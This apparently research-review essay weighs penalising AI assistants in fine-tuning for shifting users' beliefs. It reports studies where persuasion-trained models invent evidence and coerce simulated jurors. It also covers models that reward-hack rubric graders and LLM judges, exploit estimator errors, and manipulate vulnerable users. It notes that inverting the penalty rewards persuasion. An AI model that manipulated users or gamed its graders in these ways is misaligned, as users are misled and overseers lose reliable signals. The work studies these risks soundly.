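The model trained to imitate filtered dialogues seems the better compromise. Its misalignment was 0.25, about half that of the instruction-tuned model, and its task reward was nearly the same, at 0.52. The filter presumably kept dialogues in which the buyer wasn't misled. A developer could similarly use a shift estimator to filter training dialogues, without reinforcement learning. The model would have less opportunity to exploit errors in the estimator, though it would still learn from any dialogues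 the estimator wrongly approved.

Instructions reduced misalignment less reliably than training did. Telling the model to be truthful lowered misalignment from 0.40 to 0.33 in Gemma 2 27B but raised it from 0.68 to 0.75 in Llama 3 70B Instruct.

These results are encouraging only for penalties on false beliefs about a few known facts. Abdulhai and colleagues trained only on the house-selling task and didn't test the trained model on people. Their measure can't be calculated for opinions with no true answer, and it doesn't cover preferences. The simulated buyers were given fixed preferences at the start, and nobody checked whether the seller had changed what they wanted.

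The researchers do not report training against deceptive regret either, although it is closer to a general shift penalty because it does not require correct answers. Both measures use the buyer's earlier beliefs as the baseline, so neither isolates the change the seller caused.

### Later experiments reward belief change

No experiment published in 2026 appears to have penalized belief or preference change itself during fine-tuning. The nearest ones reward it.

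Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to play a prosecutor who tries to persuade a simulated juror to convict. Each case came from the records of London's Old Bailey court and had a fixed list of evidence, which made invented evidence easier to detect. After each of three exchanges, the juror reported a probability of conviction, $\mu$. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was the change in this probability:

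$$\mu_3 - \mu_0$$

With a stubborn juror who started at 0.1, training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average shift from 0.49 to 0.86, close to the maximum of 0.9. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The models also became more coercive, using phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". The trained models also invented more claims when Wei and colleagues tested them on Abdulhai and colleagues' house-selling task.

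Part of this may be specific to simulated jurors. Demanding that people update their beliefs seems unlikely to work as well, and Moore and colleagues found that ordinary prompted simulators don't reproduce how human beliefs change.

Logical arguments were associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, as were fabrication and coercion, so a penalty on the shift alone would have discouraged good arguments too. Wei and colleagues instead penalized 11 bad tactics, such as threats and misrepresentation. They balanced persuasion and honesty best by combining this penalty with guidance on acceptable tactics and a small amount of training on honest examples. But they wanted the model to keep shifting the juror's belief, and Shen and colleagues' results suggest that a model can use fewer such tactics and still have a large influence on real people.

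Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, developed a more precise way to read a simulated user. After each reply, they copy the conversation and ask the simulated user three yes-or-no questions, including whether it feels more open to the proposal than before. They don't use its answer directly. They take the probability that the model assigns to "yes", subtract the probability of "no", and average over the three questions to get a score $B_t$ between −1 and 1. The reward for that turn is

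$$\frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2}$$

If the probability of "yes" rises from 0.3 to 0.6 on all three questions and "no" takes up the rest, the score rises from −0.4 to 0.2 and the reward is 0.3. Over a whole conversation, the rewards add up to half the change from the first score to the last, so moving the user back and forth doesn't increase the total.

The trained model got full agreement from the simulated user in 52.5 percent of 120 test scenarios, compared with 35.8 percent for a model trained only on the final outcome. The result suggests that even small changes in a simulated user's state can guide training.

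Negating the same calculation would turn it into a penalty. It would detect small changes that a yes-or-no measure misses, without requiring another model to judge each reply. But the three questions measure how receptive the user is to the persuader, so a developer would have to replace them with questions about tracked statements. The probabilities would also still describe a language model's reactions rather than a human user's.

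An experiment in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reduced belief shifts in real people by changing what users saw rather than how the model was trained. Participants talked with an assistant that had a hidden objective. When the interface pointed out manipulative tactics during the conversation, their beliefs moved 12 points less towards that objective on a 0–100 scale, a reduction of 78 percent. Some of this reduction could be a demand effect, because people who have just read a warning about manipulation may be reluctant to report that they changed their minds.

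## What would a penalty in fine-tuning look like, and where would it fail?

Most of the parts of a shift penalty for chat assistants already exist in published work. The objective below combines them, but no one has tested it as a whole.

### A candidate objective

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[R(\tau) - \lambda \sum_k w_k\,\big|\hat b_k(\tau) - \hat b_k^{\text{base}}\big|\Big] - \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

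$R(\tau)$ is the task reward for a conversation $\tau$, such as a reward model's score for helpfulness. The sum is the shift penalty. For each tracked statement $k$, the shift estimator predicts the user's belief after the conversation, $\hat b_k(\tau)$, and the belief the same user would hold under the chosen baseline, $\hat b_k^{\text{base}}$. The weights $w_k$ add up to 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much each point of distance reduces the reward. The baseline could be a balanced text for disputed questions and the truth for settled facts.

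The last term, a standard part of fine-tuning from human feedback, penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the usual version, which applies a small penalty at every token (a word or part of a word). Here the term keeps conversations close to those the estimator learned from, so the estimator's predictions stay more reliable. But it also keeps the model close to a starting model that may already shift users' beliefs.

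### One training step

With group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, a training step could go like this:

1. The developer picks an opening message and a simulated user with set initial beliefs.
2. The current model has, say, eight separate conversations with that user.
3. A reward model scores each conversation for helpfulness, and the shift estimator predicts its distance from the baseline.
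4. The algorithm subtracts the penalty from each reward and compares the result with the average of the eight.
5. It makes the replies in above-average conversations more likely and those in below-average conversations less likely, while the KL term limits how far the model moves.

Measuring a shift at the end of a conversation leaves the problem of credit assignment, or working out which replies caused the shift. Abdulhai and colleagues calculated their penalty once, after the last message. With a single final score, ordinary GRPO gives every reply in the conversation the same credit. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) points out that this treats a mistake and its later repair alike.

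One solution is to score the change after each reply. If $D_t$ is the predicted distance from the baseline after reply $t$, the reward for that reply is

$$r_t = \lambda\,(D_{t-1} - D_t)$$

Suppose the distance starts at 0, rises to 10 after the first reply and 14 after the second, and falls to 4 when the assistant corrects itself in the third. At $\lambda = 0.02$ per point, the three replies get −0.20, −0.08 and +0.20. These add up to −0.08, the penalty for the final distance of 4.

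Scoring only the immediate change misses delayed effects, such as that of a harmless-looking question that prepares the user for a later argument. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in training for emotional support by combining each reply's immediate reward with the sum of all rewards from that reply onwards. In the example, that sum is −0.08 for the first reply, +0.12 for the second and +0.20 for the third. The second reply made things worse but has a positive sum because a correction followed it, which is why the method also uses the immediate reward. With this method, a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a test of emotional support rose from 68.9 to 84.2, compared with 73.6 when training used only the overall outcome.

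*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly reuses changes in a simulated user's state as a reward for each turn. Both systems reward a model for changing the user, as judged by language models. One of the two states in *EIBench* is how far the user trusts the model and wants to engage with it. A developer worried about users' growing reliance on AI might want to penalize some of what this training rewards.

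Per-turn scores are also noisier. If each estimate has an independent error of 20 points, the change between two of them has an error of about 28 points, which shifts the reward by 0.57. Estimates for neighbouring turns probably share much of their error, which would make the error in the change smaller.

### Choosing between two replies

Suppose reply A has a task reward of 0.8 and a predicted shift of 12 points from the baseline, and reply B has a reward of 0.7 and a predicted shift of 4 points. With a penalty of 0.02 per point, A scores 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56 and B scores 0.7 − 0.08 = 0.62, so training favours B. With a penalty below 0.0125 per point, it would favour A.

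The best predictor that Shen and colleagues tested had errors of about 20 points. If the true shifts differ from the predictions by independent, normal errors of that size, the chance that A shifts the user more than B is only about 61 percent. Because A's reward is 0.1 higher, B is the better choice under the objective only if A's shift is more than 5 points larger than B's. The chance of that is only about 54 percent.

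The 20 points include noise in people's ratings. If that noise made up half the variance in the measured changes, as in an earlier example, the error in predicting the belief itself would be about 12 points. The table shows how this and other assumptions change the result.

| Errors in the predicted shifts | Chance that A shifts users more | Chance that B is the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points, independent | 61% | 54% |
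| 12 points, independent | 68% | 57% |
| 20 points, correlation of 0.5 between A and B | 66% | 56% |
| 20 points, correlation of 0.9 between A and B | 81% | 63% |
| 20 points, average of 100 similar pairs, all independent | 99.8% | 86% |
| 20 points, average of very many pairs, correlation of 0.1 between pairs | 81% | 63% |

Errors that affect A and B equally cancel when the algorithm compares them, so correlation between the two replies' errors helps. When errors are correlated across different pairs, though, the part they share doesn't average out. In the last row, the error in the average difference therefore stays at about 9 points, whether there are a thousand users or a million.

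Training averages over many conversations, so independent errors mostly slow it down. An error that is the same for every reply does no harm because it leaves the ranking of replies unchanged, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains. The dangerous errors depend on how the model behaves. Suppose the estimator misses 10 points of influence whenever a reply ends with a leading question, and B ends with one. B's true shift is then 14 points and its true score is 0.42, but training would favour B every time and make leading questions more common.

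### The model exploits errors in the estimator

This has happened in recent experiments with other kinds of automated grading. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. A language model graded each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the share of criteria it judged the answer to have met. Three stronger models checked the grades, but their verdicts were not used in training.

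With the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the reward rose sharply, while the scores given by the three stronger models improved much less and then levelled off. Of the criteria that the weak grader newly counted as met, the stronger models unanimously rejected 39 percent in medicine early in training and 65 percent later. In science, the share rose from 63 to 75 percent. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent and didn't rise. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader lost a quarter of its gains after its peak. The stronger models can be wrong, but the benchmark suggests that the loss of quality was real.

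The errors a model exploits can be very crude. In one training run in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the model came to write little more than openings such as "Solution", because the grader accepted them as correct answers. A model can also exploit its simulated user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained an agent with a simulated user whose replies varied little, then tested it with a different language model playing the user. The agent's test performance first improved and then declined, even as its training reward rose. More varied simulated users prevented the decline.

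A model trained with a shift penalty would learn to influence users in ways that the estimator underestimates. If the estimator had learned that factual claims change minds, the model might instead flatter users or leave out inconvenient facts.

A common safeguard is to train several estimators and assume the worst. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes using the lowest score from a group of reward models, or lowering the average when they disagree. For a shift penalty, the developer would use the highest predicted shift, or raise the average. This doesn't help with errors that all the estimators make. According to Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, the average of $J$ estimators whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$ is only as accurate as that of

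$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Five estimators with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.5. Afrin and Shihab also prove that scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every estimator predicts 5 points, the true shift may be 5, or it may be 20 and all of them may be wrong by 15. The scores are the same in both cases.

The best remedy is therefore to measure real people's beliefs regularly during training, using the latest version of the model. The developer can stop training when predicted shifts keep falling but measured ones don't, or retrain the estimator on the new data. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar warning sign, checking the gap between the training grader and a stronger one every 20 training steps. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), notes that repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback slows this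 kind of exploitation, but each round helps less.

### Influence moves to untracked beliefs

Even a perfect estimator predicts only beliefs about the tracked statements, so the model can lower its penalty by influencing other beliefs. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar problem with lists of criteria. Language models judging the answers, even strong ones, preferred the trained model when they used the list but the original model when they didn't. The trained model covered more of the listed points, but its answers had become less accurate, less relevant and less concise, which the list didn't penalize enough.

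Some untracked beliefs may shift along with tracked ones. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) reports that when one language model amplified a belief that was important to another model, a related belief in that second model also grew stronger, while an unimportant belief stayed fairly stable. If people respond similarly, tracking one belief about a tax would partly cover related beliefs about it, but would still miss someone's growing reliance on AI advice.

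*Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model isn't always optimizing for the same criteria. A developer could rotate tracked statements in the same way, but the model could still shift beliefs that are on none of the lists. To check for this, the developer could keep a second set of statements out of training and ask people about them before and after they talk to the finished model. If shifts on these statements have grown while shifts on the tracked ones have shrunk, the model's influence has probably moved to beliefs the penalty doesn't track. This check is the best available way to notice the problem, though it doesn't prevent it.

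### Replies become evasive

A penalty on shifts can lead training to favour vague answers, because a reply that tells the user nothing will rarely change a belief. Suppose a full answer has a task reward of 0.8 and moves the user 20 points from the baseline, while a vague one has a reward of 0.45 and moves the user 1 point. With a penalty of 0.02 per point, the vague answer scores higher, at 0.43 against 0.40. The cautious objectives that Carroll and colleagues examined in 2024 have the same weakness.

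For settled facts, using the truth as the baseline removes this incentive if the user starts out wrong. For disputed questions, the developer could penalize only shifts beyond a tolerance. If the first 10 points are exempt, the full answer scores 0.60, the highest score. But reply A in the earlier example then outscores reply B by 0.76 to 0.70, and the assistant can also manipulate the user by up to 10 points without penalty.

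The task reward can also counteract evasion if it measures whether users got the information they needed. A short quiz after users talk with the model would test this more directly than a satisfaction rating. But rewarding completeness could also increase persuasion. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, it was associated with longer answers that contained more claims, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments, more claims usually went with more persuasion.

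### Averages hide concentrated harm

If a model shifts 2 percent of users by 40 points and the rest not at all, the average shift is 0.8 points and the average penalty is 0.016. Training would still reinforce a habit that caused these shifts, such as a very warm tone, if it raised the average reward by 0.02.

A model that manipulates only vulnerable users is easier to deter, because the penalty for each of those conversations is 0.8. But the estimator has to recognize these users. If they write like everyone else, the estimator can only predict the average of 0.8 points for every user. When a model treats vulnerable users differently, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the conversation must contain a cue that an estimator could also learn to use.

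A first step is to report the spread of shifts as well as the average. In the *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* experiment, warnings reduced the average shift towards the hidden objective from 15.3 points to 3.3, but the standard deviation fell only from 25.0 to 22.6. If the shifts were normally distributed, about 17 percent of people who were warned would still have moved more than 25 points towards the objective, compared with 35 percent of those who weren't. Part of that spread is noise in the ratings.

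A penalty on squared shifts would give large shifts more weight. With the same average shift of 0.8 points, the average square is 32 in the concentrated case and 0.64 if every user moves equally. The developer could instead penalize the average of the largest 5 percent of predicted shifts, which is 16 points in the concentrated case. Both penalties are sensitive to noise because the largest predictions include many errors. Training on extra simulated users who are easily influenced would help, if developers could make them realistic.

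### Shifts build up over months

An assistant that moves a user half a point a day would move them 14 points in 28 days if the effects simply added up, yet no single conversation would look worrying. Squaring the shifts, which is a remedy for concentrated harm, makes this problem worse because it favours slow influence. With squaring, 28 daily shifts of half a point give a total of 7, while a single shift of 14 points gives 196.

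Lasting influence of this kind seems possible. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial in which participants talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after, they said whether they would choose an AI or a human to talk to about personal issues. The main finding is that AI emotional support shifted preferences even among people who hadn't chosen it.

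But effects don't always accumulate. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people became less attracted to a chatbot over three weeks. It also notes that another study, which linked longer chatbot use to loneliness and emotional dependence, had no control group. Multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations is therefore a poor way to predict the total effect.

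The developer could instead simulate a long series of conversations and penalize the total distance from the baseline, but errors in the simulated user would accumulate too. A trial that follows randomly assigned people for months would be more reliable, but its results would come too late for most training runs. They would mainly help the developer correct the estimator and decide whether to keep a model in use.

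### Consent and privacy

All of these remedies require more data about what people believe. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of personal data that reveal someone's political opinions, religious beliefs or health, unless the person explicitly consents or another exception applies. An estimator that infers this information from ordinary chats would probably produce such data, even if nobody asked the user a question.

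Meaningful consent is hard to get. Someone can agree to answer questions about taxes, but can't easily foresee what a model might infer about their religion from a conversation about schools. Telling people exactly what the researchers are measuring may also change their answers. Volunteers may also differ from people who decline. People in a crisis are probably less likely to volunteer, so an estimator could be least accurate for the users who most need protection.

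A developer could reduce these problems by paying volunteers to answer belief questions, training the estimator on their data, and applying it only to simulated conversations, which would avoid the need for belief profiles of ordinary users. But tracking slow changes in real users requires linking each person's conversations over time, which creates records that privacy rules are meant to limit. Keeping the data only briefly and reporting only group averages would help, though averages over small groups can still reveal information about individuals.

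The estimator also needs protection, because changing the sign of the penalty turns it into a reward for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues have already used a model of this kind to make assistants more persuasive.

### Alternatives to a penalty

The simplest alternative is to leave user approval out of the reward. Developers could instead use ratings from experts outside the conversation. This would remove a direct incentive to flatter users, but it wouldn't prevent other kinds of influence. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people discussed topics with a voice assistant that argued for an assigned position. The assistant was sycophantic in nearly every conversation, but this didn't affect how much people changed their opinions. It was most persuasive when the assigned position matched the model's own default. An assistant that never flatters could still shift users' opinions towards its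 defaults, and outside raters who share its views might not notice.

Optimizing over shorter horizons means rewarding each reply for its immediate result, so the model earns no reward for changing users so that they are easier to please later. In the 2022 recommender experiment, Carroll and colleagues compared this approach with their penalty. The table gives the sum of the three engagement scores.

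| Recommender | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizes the next step only | 9.69 | 12.90 |
| Optimizes many steps | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Shortening the horizon helped when there was no penalty, but the penalty helped more and worked best over many steps. The comparison is biased toward the penalty because the penalty directly rewards the score being compared. Shortening the horizon also doesn't stop training from rewarding quick persuasion, and it may discourage an assistant from asking a question before giving advice.

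The third alternative is to use shift estimates only to audit finished models. Because training never uses the estimates, the model can't learn to exploit their errors, and the developer needs only average shifts, which are easier to estimate than individual ones. Audits can still mislead if a developer tests many versions and releases the one with the lowest estimate. If ten versions have the same true effect and each estimate has an independent standard error of 2 points, the lowest estimate will be about 3 points too low on average. The developer should therefore test the chosen version again with new participants. For now, auditing seems the most defensible use of shift estimates, though it can only detect problems, not fix them.

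### What developers' evaluations measure

Developers' published evaluations don't yet do this for ordinary conversations. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks covered by its Frontier Safety Framework. An evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro by Akbulut and colleagues at DeepMind counts manipulative cues and changes in people's beliefs or choices, but only when someone directs the model to persuade. It provides little information about which way the model moves people who simply ask for advice.

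OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It has since added sycophancy tests, but the voice experiment suggests that these can be a poor guide to how much a model changes users' opinions.

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, independent researchers Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) audited five language models in conversations where users wanted information or advice and nobody had told the model to persuade. They counted the models' persuasion techniques and compared them with those in people's Reddit answers on the same topics. Conversations about mental health contained more techniques based on emotion and on how users interpret their situation. This audit comes closer to ordinary use, but it measures what the models write rather than how users' views change. To estimate induced shifts, a developer would have to combine conversations like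 these with belief ratings and a randomly assigned comparison group.
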